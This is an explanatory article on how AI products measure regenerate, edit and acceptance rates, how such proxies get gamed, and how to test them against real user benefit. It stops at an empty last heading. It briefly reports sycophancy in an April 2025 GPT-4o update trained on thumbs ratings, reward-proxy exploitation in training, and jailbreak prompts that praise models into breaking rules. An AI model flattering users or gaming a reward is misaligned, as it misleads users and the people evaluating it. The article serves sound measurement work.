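# Regenerate, edit and acceptance rates in AI products: how they are gamed and how to use them

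## What AI products record about their users, and why it is tempting to optimise

AI products record what users do after getting an answer, such as asking for another one, editing it or coming back the next day. These actions are called behavioural signals when a product's makers treat them as evidence of the answer's quality. Chatbots and coding assistants collect these signals in very large numbers. Companies use them to compare versions of a model, to decide which version to release and, in some cases, to train the next one. Every such signal is a proxy, meaning a quantity that a team measures in place of the one that matters. No log records what matters here, which is whether the answer helped the user.

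### The records one email leaves

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to draft an email to a landlord about a broken boiler. The first draft is stiff, so the user presses the button for another. The second is better. The user changes two of its ten sentences in the chat window, copies the text, pastes it into a mail program and closes the tab.

The user gave no rating, but the log now shows that they regenerated the first draft, then edited and copied the second. It also records the time between these events and the end of the session, and by next week it will show whether the user came back. Teams turn such events into rates. The regenerate rate is the share of answers for which the user asks for another, which here is one of two, or 50%. The edit rate can be the share of outputs that the user changes (also one of two here) or the share of the text that changes (two of the ten sentences in the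 second draft, or 20%), so a team has to say which it means. The log doesn't record what happens after the paste, so it would look the same if the user rewrote the whole email in the mail program.

Coding assistants record somewhat different data. Tools such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor suggest code while a programmer types, and the programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion. The acceptance rate is the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown. Programmers often accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the Copilot team therefore also counts retained characters, which are accepted characters that are still in the file after a set time.

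Rejections are harder to identify, because a programmer who doesn't want a suggestion usually just keeps typing, so the product needs a rule for when to count no response as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, the documentation of an open-source training project, describes one such rule. The software logs a rejection if the user makes some other edit or if ten seconds pass without a press of the Tab key, so it also counts a rejection when a programmer stops to answer the phone.

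These are the signals that come up most often:

| Signal | What the user does | Usual reading | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Presses a rating button | Liked or disliked the answer | Explicit |
| Reaction | Attaches an emoji, such as a heart | Liked the answer | Explicit |
| Regenerate | Asks for another answer to the same request | The answer was poor | Implicit |
| Edit | Changes the output | Close, but not right | Implicit |
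| Accept | Takes a suggestion into the file | Useful | Implicit |
| Retained characters | Leaves accepted text in place | Still useful later | Implicit |
| Hide | Dismisses a suggestion | Unwanted | Implicit |
| Copy | Copies the output | Good enough to use elsewhere | Implicit |
| Follow-up message | Rephrases, corrects, complains or gives thanks | Depends on the wording | Usually implicit |
| Abandon | Leaves without using the answer | Gave up | Implicit |
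| Return (retention) | Is still active after a set number of days | The product is worth coming back to | Implicit |

The "usual reading" column is guesswork. A product that doesn't log copying would file the boiler email under "abandon".

### Asking users and watching them

Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives deliberately, while implicit feedback is a by-product of the user doing something else. Usage of the terms varies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) call heart reactions "implicit", although a user who presses a heart is plainly expressing an opinion. Follow-up messages fit neither category neatly, since a correction such as "no, the meeting is on Tuesday" is a judgement that nobody requested.

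Teams like implicit signals mainly because they don't have to ask users for anything. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how researchers use human feedback, points out that collecting a rating for every output is expensive and slow. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) adds that asking can disrupt the user. Most people also ignore the rating buttons. At Meta, Han and colleagues found hearts on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. The hearts were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them as a warm way to end a conversation. A team that looks only at hearts therefore learns very little about people who came for other help, such as with a spreadsheet. By contrast, the product logs whether or not each user regenerates an answer. The volume of data can be huge. According to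 *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain), the model behind Cursor's Tab feature, which predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day.

The records also arrive quickly, and they come from the people the product is meant to serve. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the same company's coding agent, Composer, which carries out whole programming tasks on request. They usually have the user's response within an hour of a suggested edit, and can turn a batch of responses into a new version of the model in about five hours. They also argue that developers can simulate a programmer's computer convincingly for training, but not the programmer. Han and colleagues make a similar case against relying on paid annotators, who work from written guidelines and may not want what ordinary users want.

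Companies also have a commercial reason to optimise these numbers. GitHub advises businesses trying out Copilot to watch the acceptance rate as an indicator of value and user satisfaction, so customers judge the purchase by the same number that engineers use to judge a model. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success, but it does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes returning as a sign that the product is useful. That may be right, but people also return to things out of habit.

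These records are noisy, and researchers disagree about how much usable information they contain. Liu and colleagues took users' follow-up messages from two public collections of chatbot conversations and tested whether the content of the complaints could improve a model. It helped on a benchmark of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, think the signal is much better than that result suggests, and blame the way researchers score it. In 1,000 cases from real conversations, they gave two models a flawed answer and asked each for an improved one, once with the user's complaint attached and once without. The larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without; the smaller model fixed it 53% and 26% of the time. But another AI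 model, asked to compare the two revisions side by side, tended to prefer the one written without the complaint. Even when only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge picked it just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

The gains on real conversations are probably less reliable than they look. An AI model also judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Its test was whether the revision addressed the complaint, which somewhat favours revisions written after reading the complaint. The evidence is firmer for answers in which the researchers had planted errors. Agreement there was 0.81, and the complaints still helped, lifting the smaller model from 42.7% to 77.9%. But the model that wrote those complaints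 knew exactly what was wrong, and few users know that much.

So what users write back does contain real information, though nobody has established how much. Much of it concerns the user more than the answer. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real complaints, it classified only 47.9% as containing anything that should apply to everyone asking the same question. In their example of the rest, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan. A press of the regenerate button alone conveys much less than these written complaints.

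### From training to release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT, and GitHub's accounts of Copilot follow much the same order.

1. **Training with a reward.** Developers take a model that already writes fluently, give it prompts and let it respond. A scoring system assigns each response a number, the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. OpenAI combines many rewards, for correctness, safety, whether users like the answer and so on, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.
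2. **Offline evaluation.** The team runs the new candidate on stored tasks, with no live users. GitHub, for instance, inserts the candidate's code into real projects and measures how often they still build and pass their tests.
3. **Trial by staff.** Employees use the candidate in their own work and report what seems off.
4. **A/B test.** The company assigns a small share of users at random to the candidate, leaves the others on the current model, and compares what the two groups do.
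5. **Release.** The candidate replaces the current model, and its users' actions start filling the logs for the next round.

A team can use a behavioural signal in this cycle as a check or as a reward. To use it as a check, people look at the acceptance rate in the A/B test after training and decide whether to ship. A signal used only this way is a validator. If the team instead uses the signal as a reward in step 1, the training procedure pushes the model towards whatever raises it.

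GitHub and Cursor use acceptance differently in developing their code-suggestion models. For Copilot's "next edit suggestions", GitHub has a large reasoning model grade each proposed edit against written criteria and uses the grades as the reward. Its engineers look at how often programmers accept or hide suggestions only when a candidate model reaches its A/B test. At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues use acceptance as the reward for the Tab model. An accepted suggestion scores above zero, a rejected one scores below zero, and showing nothing scores zero.

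The same data can be used both to evaluate a model and to train it. Han and colleagues trained a reward model, which predicts a user's reaction to a response (here, whether it will get a heart). They say it can be used to estimate before release whether a new chatbot will please users, and to supply the reward in training. OpenAI used thumbs ratings for both evaluation and training in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. Using the ratings for both purposes makes the evaluation less informative, because a model trained to win thumbs-up would be expected to score well on them in the A/B test whether or not its answers had improved.

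Using a signal as a reward optimises it harder than using it as a check. A check affects a handful of decisions a year, each made by a person. A reward acts at every step of training, and training will exploit any way of raising the number, including ways no one on the team has thought of. Repeated checks can also put some pressure on the signal. GitHub tested nearly thirty candidate models over one summer without finding one good enough to replace the model in use, and a team that keeps building candidates until one raises the acceptance rate is slowly optimising for that rate.

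### Goodhart's law

This hazard is usually called Goodhart's law, a name that comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation by controlling the quantity of money, which economists can measure in several ways. Each bank tended to pick the measure that had so far tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, often most severely for the measure the bank had targeted. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018) he recalls this as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, that others later took seriously.

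Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns genuine regularities that depend on the arrangements in force when the data were collected. Acceptance rates fit this description well. Programmers do tend to accept good suggestions, but most of the data behind that observation come from models that were not trained to get their suggestions accepted.

The version that most people quote is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities, in *‘Improving ratings’*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (She was drawing on Keith Hoskin, who had put it in nearly the same words a year earlier.)

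In 2003 the British government told family doctors to see patients with urgent requests within 48 hours, and offered each practice about £11,000 a year for meeting the target. Some practices responded by refusing to book appointments in advance, so a patient couldn't arrange to come in next Thursday. *Targets for GPs to see patients within 48 hours may be scrapped* (Laurance, 2005) reports that the prime minister, Tony Blair, seemed baffled when a member of a television audience complained to him about it. The target did some good. The health secretary said that the vast majority of patients could now see a doctor within 48 hours, whereas in 1997 most people had complained of waiting a week or more. But nobody could any longer tell from the 48-hour figure whether a practice offered quick access or had stopped taking advance bookings, and the government proposed to pay practices instead for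 seeing patients on the day they asked for.

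## Counting the signals and finding what else moves them

Every rate in the boiler-email example is a fraction, and a team has some freedom in choosing the denominator. That choice can determine which of two models looks better.

### Formulas and denominators

Start with the regenerate rate:

$$\text{regenerate rate} = \frac{\text{answers for which the user asks for another}}{\text{all answers}}$$

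Suppose ten people each send one request to model A. Nine keep the first answer, and the tenth presses the regenerate button four times before settling on the fifth answer. That makes four regenerates out of 14 answers, or 29%. Ten more people each send one request to model B, and three of them press the button once. That makes three regenerates out of 13 answers, or 23%, so B looks better. But the share of requests that led to any regenerate is 10% for A and 30% for B, which makes A look better. Dividing by answers lets one persistent user dominate the result, while counting requests treats a person who presses once the same as a person who presses forty times. Both rates are easy to compute, so a team can track them together.

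Both versions of the edit rate need a formula. By count, it is

$$\text{edit rate by count} = \frac{\text{outputs the user changes}}{\text{outputs the user keeps}}$$

For the share of the text that changes, let $x$ be the text the model wrote and $y$ the text the user ended up with. Then

$$\text{normalised edit distance} = \frac{d(x,y)}{\max(|x|,|y|)}$$

Here $d(x,y)$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn $x$ into $y$, and $|x|$ and $|y|$ are the lengths in characters. Dividing by the length of the longer text keeps the result between 0 (untouched) and 1 (completely rewritten).

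The two versions can give very different results. Say a model writes a 1,000-character email that invites the plumber on Tuesday, and the user corrects this to Thursday. That takes two edits, so the normalised distance is 0.2%, although the mistake would have ruined the email. The edit rate by count treats this correction the same as a complete rewrite. Now say the user moves a 300-character paragraph from the end to the beginning. The formula has no operation for moving text, so this counts as up to 300 deletions and 300 insertions, or 60%, though the wording hasn't changed. The result also depends on how the distances are averaged. If a user completely rewrites a 50-character subject line and leaves a 4,950-character report alone, the average of the two distances is 50%, but only 1% of all the text changed.

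For code suggestions the usual formulas are

$$\text{acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{suggestions accepted}}{\text{suggestions shown}}$$

$$\text{retained characters per suggestion} = \frac{\text{accepted characters still in the file after time } t}{\text{suggestions shown}}$$

A raw total of retained characters rises when more people use the product, so a team has to divide it by the number of suggestions shown, accepted characters or active programmers. The time $t$ also matters, since text that is still there after thirty seconds may be gone a few hours later.

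The acceptance rate leaves out every moment at which the tool showed nothing, so a company can raise it without improving the model at all. Jackson and colleagues recount that in 2022 Parth Thakkar found a filter of this kind in GitHub Copilot. It computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and the tool stayed silent if the score was below 15%. (They don't know what the score predicted, but their best guess is the chance of acceptance.)

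Suppose a tool has 100 chances to make a suggestion. The programmer would accept with a probability of 40% in half of them and 10% in the other half. If the tool always makes a suggestion, the programmer accepts 25 of 100 on average. If it makes suggestions only in the first half, the programmer accepts 20 of 50, and the acceptance rate rises from 25% to 40%. The programmer misses five suggestions they would have accepted and avoids 45 they would have rejected.

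### Showing less and scoring more

To see both sides of that trade, a team can count accepted suggestions per opportunity, where an opportunity is any moment at which the tool could have suggested something:

$$\frac{\text{accepted}}{\text{opportunities}} = \frac{\text{shown}}{\text{opportunities}} \times \frac{\text{accepted}}{\text{shown}}$$

GitHub has published how the two factors on the right changed in three 2025 releases of Copilot's next edit suggestions, each A/B tested against the model then in use. Jackson and colleagues report both changes for a new version of Cursor's Tab model, which Cursor had trained on acceptances and rejections. The last column below multiplies the two changes together, assuming all are relative changes.

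| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions per opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +29.7% |
| GitHub, May 2025 | -18.8% | +23.2% | 0.0% |
| GitHub, November 2025 | -24.5% | +26.5% | -4.5% |
| Cursor Tab | -21% | +28% | +1% |

GitHub's biggest improvement came in November and its smallest in April if we measure by acceptance rate, but the order is reversed if we measure by accepted suggestions per opportunity. A team that looked only at the acceptance rate would also think that the new Tab model had made Cursor far more useful, even though programmers were accepting about as many suggestions as before.

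The quieter models may still be improvements. For every 100 suggestions programmers saw before GitHub's May release, they saw 81 after it and accepted the same number as before, so they saw 19 fewer unwanted suggestions. GitHub built that release because developers had complained of too many suggestions. The November release is harder to judge because programmers also accepted slightly fewer suggestions. GitHub doesn't publish the underlying acceptance rate, but suppose it was 30% under the old model. For every 100 suggestions the old model showed, programmers accepted 30, while the new model showed about 76 and they accepted 28.7. They lost 1.3 useful suggestions and saw about 23 fewer unwanted ones. The release was an improvement if the harm from seeing an unwanted suggestion is more than about 6% of the benefit of a good one.

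It may well do that much harm. Programmers have to read a suggestion to reject it, and both companies say that too many suggestions break a programmer's concentration, though neither gives a figure for the harm. The rate at which programmers hid GitHub's suggestions is consistent with this. It fell by 17.5% in April, 20.0% in May and 25.6% in November. If that rate is a share of the suggestions shown, hides per opportunity fell by about 3%, 35% and 44%, so the May and November releases, which showed fewer suggestions, reduced annoyance far more than the April release did.

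Another weakness of acceptance rates is that optimising for them can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub came to this conclusion after originally tuning Copilot's ordinary code completions for the highest acceptance rate it could get. Suppose one model only offers a closing bracket, which programmers accept 60% of the time, and another offers 300-character functions, which they accept 25% of the time, keeping two thirds of the text. The bracket model has the higher acceptance rate, but it leaves an average of 0.6 characters in the file per suggestion, against 50 for the other.

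GitHub therefore began to optimise for accepted and retained characters too, among other measures. Its later completions model raised retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. If GitHub divided both by suggestions shown, each accepted suggestion now leaves about 7% more text in the file. But counting retained characters favours long suggestions, so a long comment that nobody bothers to delete scores better than a short fix for a serious bug.

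### What one press can mean

The examples so far have assumed that users regenerate output because they dislike it and accept output because they like it. There is little research on how often that is true, and hardly any of it concerns the regenerate button.

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) is one of the few studies to touch on the regenerate button. It reports a survey of 526 ChatGPT users from May 2023, when ChatGPT asked people who had regenerated an answer whether the new one was better, worse or the same. Of the respondents, 62.9% had answered that question at least once. The researchers sought people who gave feedback, so the figure can't be generalized to ordinary users, and they didn't ask why people had regenerated. ChatGPT's question was still a sensible idea, since a user who says the second answer is worse probably had some reason for regenerating other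 than a hopeless first answer.

The other evidence is anecdotal. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, a user complains that ChatGPT no longer keeps earlier versions of an answer. The user had always pressed the regenerate button to collect several versions and choose among them. The change could lower the regenerate rate, because regenerating would now discard an answer that might have been the best one. A team watching the rate might have mistaken the drop for an improvement in the model.

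Curiosity may well be another motive for pressing a regenerate button. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) describes an experiment in which people answering quiz questions could click a button to see an AI's prediction. One participant reported clicking on maths questions out of curiosity, having noticed that the AI often got them wrong. That button fetched a first answer rather than a second, so this is only indirect evidence about regenerating.

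Sometimes a software fault causes extra regenerates. A user of the search company Kagi's assistant reported, in *Assistant regenerate button returns the previous response*, that pressing the button instantly brought back the same text. Users who see this are likely to press it again, which adds regenerates to the log that have nothing to do with the model. Cloudscape, a set of design guidelines from Amazon Web Services, recommends letting users regenerate both completed answers and those they stopped partway, so a team also has to decide whether to count stopped answers in the denominator.

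Edits and acceptances can also have several causes. A user may edit an email to fix a mistake, to remove a "Kind regards" they would never write, to add a boiler serial number that only they know, or to ask for a rent reduction, having decided to do so halfway through. A programmer may accept a suggestion because it is right, or because fixing a half-right one takes less work than starting again. Even sharing an answer is ambiguous. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *UXBench*, a study of logs from a large Chinese AI assistant, that people share answers they like and also answers they want to complain about.

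### What users type next

Since a click on the button reveals so little, researchers have turned to the messages users send after an answer. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users repeated a request without adding anything in 4.77% of messages, which is probably the closest public figure to a regenerate rate. Opening messages, which can't be repeats, made up 27.07% of the total, so repeats were 6.5% of follow-ups. Users tried again with some feedback in another 26.51% of messages, or 36% of follow-ups.

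Hong and colleagues found far more repetition, counting 10,337 repeats and 4,773 rephrased requests in 40,000 sessions, but only 65 presses of the dislike button. The two counts of repeats aren't comparable, because one is per message and the other per session, and the researchers identified repeats differently. Hong and colleagues used a rule to find messages with very similar wording, then had a model check the matches. By either count, users repeat themselves far more often than they press dislike.

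Someone still has to write the rules for reading these messages. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which covers programmers' conversations with an AI assistant, labels a turn "satisfied" if the programmer says thanks or moves on smoothly to the next step. It also has a "cannot judge" label for turns with too little evidence either way, which seems wise. A riskier rule counts an apology in the AI's next reply as a sign that the programmer was dissatisfied. This may work well for one model, but a new model that apologises less would appear to have happier users.

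Liu and colleagues, whose training results were mixed, also studied how often users give feedback and what leads to it. They took 34 conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs, and about 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users had come to a website to compare models. They read every user message after the first and marked praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for something that was missing.

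By this count, feedback was common, but very little of it was praise. In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS, 43 of 74 second messages did, and 24 of 25 from the fifth onwards.

These shares are probably too high for chatbot use in general. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier collection of feedback examples, so they were bound to contain feedback. The definition is also broad. Asking the model to label the y-axis of a plot counts as negative feedback, although the user may have liked the plot and thought of the label afterward. People whose first answer was fine are also less likely to reach a fifth message.

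Liu and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to find feedback in larger samples. According to the hand labels, 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, but it found only 36% of all the feedback. Despite these errors, they used a published rubric to compare how well prompts were written, taking from each collection 1,000 that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to complaints and 1,000 chosen at random.

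In LMSYS, the prompts that led to complaints scored slightly below the random ones, so some of the dissatisfaction may reflect badly written requests as much as bad answers. The prompts that led to praise scored lowest of all. The researchers found that many of these were jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to break its own rules, in which the user praised the model to encourage it. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise scored highest, and the researchers think users there may have been rewarding good answers to demanding requests. A team that pooled praise from both datasets would not know whether it was rewarding good answers or successful jailbreaks.

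Each training experiment used 20,000 conversations. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write new answers to requests where the user had complained about the original answer, giving it either the request and the complaint or the request alone. They then trained two small models on the results. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of short questions, including the complaint raised the trained models' scores in three of four comparisons and left the fourth unchanged. On WildBench, which is harder, it lowered scores in all four. The worst case was the Mistral-7B model trained on WildChat, which scored 51.7 without the complaints and 31.8 with them. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already explicit about what the user wants, so a model that has learned to infer unstated wishes follows them less closely.

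The paper also tests the simplest method, which promotes answers that drew praise and suppresses those that drew complaints. With this method, Vicuna-7B's score barely changed on MT-Bench and fell on WildBench, while Mistral-7B improved slightly with one collection and clearly with the other.

Jin and colleagues had more success with similar data. They also rewrote answers using users' follow-ups, but they discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, and they gave the model they were training a summary of each user's preferences. The trained model beat their comparison models at following instructions and suiting individual users, and they found the filtering essential.

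### What else moves the rates

Even if a team knew exactly what each button press meant, its rates could change because of confounders, which are factors unrelated to the quality of the answers.

| Confounder | How it can move a signal |
|---|---|
| Task mix | Users bring more poems and fewer factual questions, and people regenerate poems more |
| User mix | A marketing campaign brings in beginners, who accept suggestions that experts would reject |
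| Latency | Slow answers make people give up or send fewer messages |
| Interface changes | A bigger button attracts more presses, and a hidden one fewer |
| Novelty | People play with a new feature for a few weeks, then settle down |
| Employer mandates | A manager counts AI use, so programmers accept suggestions and then delete them |
| Who rates | A small group of keen users supplies most of the ratings |

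The mix of users matters because people want different things. From the histories of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues inferred that 36.0% preferred concise answers and 49.9% expansive ones. The edit rate for a model that writes shorter answers might therefore rise or fall depending on who used it that month. GitHub also found that some developers asked for fewer suggestions from its tool and others asked for more.

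People who rate answers also differ from other users. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, daily users were more likely to have pressed a thumbs button, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written a comment, though both associations were weak. Among the 78 respondents who had given no feedback through ChatGPT's own buttons and forms, the most common reason was that they didn't know they could.

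The best evidence on latency and interface comes from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. To save money, the site stored answers to common prompts. When a prompt came up again, the site randomly either had the model write a new answer, which appeared as it was written, or replayed a stored one, which appeared almost at once.

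*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that replaying a stored answer all at once, instead of letting it unfold on screen, lowered its chance of winning by about 26 percentage points, excluding ties. The 265 stored texts that appeared in both forms won 57% of their votes when they unfolded and 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters were also more likely to call the replayed version superficial or incorrect, although the wording was identical. This ran against the expectation of the site's designers, who had thought that faster answers might seem more fluent or reliable, so a team shouldn't assume it can guess the direction of a confounder's effect. Many of the prompts were simple, such as asking for the capital of France, and the effect may differ for harder work.

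Waiting time had a different effect. Among answers that did unfold on screen, Chen and colleagues found no sign that slower ones won more votes or fewer. But when the wait doubled, the chance that a visitor asked a second question fell by about 1.3 points, from 23.1%. Most of the loss came from the slowest fifth of conversations. In WildChat, too, people were less likely to send another message after a slow reply. A team that used follow-up messages as a sign of quality would thus mark down a model for running on busy servers. (It would also mark down a model that answered the question fully the first time.)

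### When every rate improves and the total gets worse

A change in task mix can make a better model look worse by raising its overall regenerate rate. Suppose people regenerate 20% of answers to creative requests, where they like to see alternatives, and 4% of answers to factual ones. A new model lowers both rates, but it writes so much better that people start using it for stories and speeches, and creative requests grow from a fifth of the total to half.

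| Request type | Old share | Old regenerate rate | New share | New regenerate rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative | 20% | 20% | 50% | 18% |
| Factual | 80% | 4% | 50% | 3.5% |
| All requests | 100% | 7.2% | 100% | 10.75% |

The total is the average of the separate rates, weighted by their shares:

$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of answers that belong to task type $k$ and $r_k$ is the regenerate rate for that type. The old total is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 4% = 7.2%, and the new one is 0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 3.5% = 10.75%. On a dashboard that shows only the total, the better model looks like a disaster. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

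The team can stratify the data by comparing the old and new rates separately for creative and factual requests. If it still wants a single number, it can apply the new rates to the old shares. That gives 0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × 3.5% = 6.4%, so the better answers lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points and the change in what people asked for raised it by 4.35.

Stratifying is only as useful as the categories. If "creative" used to mean birthday limericks and now includes whole short stories, the 20% and the 18% were measured on different work. A team can split the category further, but only by things it has recorded, and it probably hasn't recorded whether an employee's boss was tracking their numbers.

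### What randomising can and cannot fix

An A/B test deals with many of these problems at once. If you choose at random who gets the new model, both groups will have roughly equal numbers of beginners, enthusiasts and people with demanding bosses, even if nobody has recorded who they are. A marketing campaign or a school holiday will also affect both groups.

Users' behaviour can still change after they are randomised. In the example above, people with the new model would begin to write more stories during the test, and the total regenerate rate would rise in their group just as it did on the dashboard. The new model would have caused the extra regenerates, but the team would be wrong to conclude that its answers are worse. To avoid this mistake, the team could group users by what they asked for before the test began, or compare only each person's first request. It could also randomise requests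 instead of people, picking the model after the user has typed the question. GitHub describes its tests in roughly this way, with candidate models receiving a small percentage of real requests. The drawback is that one person may then use both models, and if they don't come back the next week, the team can't tell which model caused them to leave.

Randomising doesn't remove the novelty effect either, because only one group gets something new. The usual remedy is to run the test for longer and see whether the difference fades.

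A randomised test measures how a change affects the signal, but not what the signal means. The draw at compar:IA was random and the drop in votes was real, but the text on the screen was no worse. GitHub's November release has a milder version of the same problem. The new model produced better suggestions, according to GitHub, but it also produced them faster, so both may have contributed to the 26.5% rise in the acceptance rate. GitHub could separate the two effects by adding a third test group that gets the new model with a short delay.

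## Testing whether a signal tracks any benefit to the user

Even with a third test group, GitHub wouldn't know whether programmers got more done. A team can find that out only by measuring the benefit separately from the signal and checking whether the two rise and fall together.

### Setting up the comparison

The team first has to name the outcome that matters to the user. For the boiler email, it is whether the landlord had the boiler mended. For a coding assistant, it might be how long a programmer takes to produce code that works. A second behavioural signal can't replace that outcome, so the link Han and colleagues found between hearts and return visits doesn't show that hearts track a benefit to the user.

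Next, the team has to measure the outcome without relying on the signal or on the user's opinion of the product. If users asked for help fixing a boiler, the team could write to a small random sample of them a week later and ask whether the boiler works, though this still relies on users' own reports. For code, the team can time the task and run tests that the programmer can't see.

The team can then compare the signal with the outcome across users or across models. Comparing across users tests whether people who accept more suggestions also get more done. Comparing across models tests whether the model with the higher acceptance rate helps people more, which is what a team choosing a model needs to know. The results can differ. Experienced programmers might accept more suggestions and finish sooner whichever model they use, in which case acceptance would predict speed across users but be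 useless for choosing a model. A signal that barely predicts how well one person does might still rank models correctly, because differences between individuals average out over many users. A bias that affects all of a model's users doesn't average out, though. If a model writes buggy code that looks correct, its acceptance rate will be too high however many people use it.

Comparing a signal across models also requires a fair number of them. There are six ways to rank three models, so a worthless signal will match the true order one time in six. With five models, the chance falls to one in 120.

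Finally, the team should assign models to users at random. Otherwise, it may credit the newest model with results that came from the effort of the keen programmers who chose it.

### What acceptance rates track

GitHub tested its own signal early on by comparing it with programmers' opinions rather than their results. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) emailed a survey to 17,420 people using a free preview of Copilot. They matched 2,047 replies to usage logs, though the paper's introduction gives the number of survey responses as 2,631. Respondents rated their agreement with 12 statements, such as "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the answers into one score for perceived productivity.

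Ziegler and colleagues found that the acceptance rate predicted how productive Copilot users said they felt better than any other measure they tried, including the share of accepted suggestions still in the file between thirty seconds and ten minutes later. But the correlation was only 0.24, so the acceptance rate accounts for about 6% (0.24 squared) of the variation in the survey score. Even that 6% may not mean that good suggestions made people feel productive, since someone who already likes Copilot may both accept more suggestions and give it higher marks. Ziegler and colleagues recommend the acceptance rate only for coarse monitoring. They also cite an earlier study of 25 participants that found no significant correlation between how long people took on their tasks and their survey answers.

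*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured performance directly. In the study, 243 people, mostly computer science students, spent 35 minutes each on short programming tasks. A task counted as complete only if the code passed hidden tests. One group worked without AI and took 400 seconds per task on average. Everyone else had one of seven models, which either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, except for the GPT-4o group, which they added later.

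Three of the model types came in both forms. The times and helpfulness ratings below combine the two.

| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted | Chat messages copied from | Helpfulness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds more | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds less | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

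The models ranked in the same order on acceptance, copying and the helpfulness ratings, with CodeLlama-34b last. Yet people worked faster with CodeLlama-34b than with CodeLlama-7b. In the chat groups the difference was 22.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 38.7%.

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance. That is a broad conclusion to draw from so few models, and the gap between acceptance rates of 5% and 9% could easily be chance (p = 0.19). The comparison between CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 is more persuasive. Programmers accepted GPT-3.5's suggestions three times as often, which is very unlikely to be chance, but they finished each task only 14 seconds sooner. A team that treated the acceptance rate as a measure of benefit would have expected a much larger difference.

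Participants did have reasons to dislike CodeLlama-34b. More than half of the comments on its autocomplete complained that it lacked context, and some of its suggestions were in the wrong programming language. In chat it took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the other models, although this didn't measurably slow anyone's work.

Whether accepted code stayed in the file was a better guide to time savings. After 15, 30 and 60 seconds, code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b had survived more often than code from CodeLlama-7b, which fits the time savings. In GitHub's survey, though, survival was worse than acceptance at predicting how productive people felt. Acceptance may reflect how helpful a tool feels, while survival may reflect how much it helps. But programmers accepted only one in twenty of CodeLlama-34b's suggestions, so its code may have survived more often because they took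 only the best ones.

Offline tests also got the direction of the differences between models right, but they exaggerated the size. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the chat version of GPT-3.5 beat the chat version of CodeLlama-34b by 85%. Participants who used GPT-3.5 were only 8.3% faster than those who used CodeLlama, with a confidence interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster.

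### How programmers misjudge their own speed

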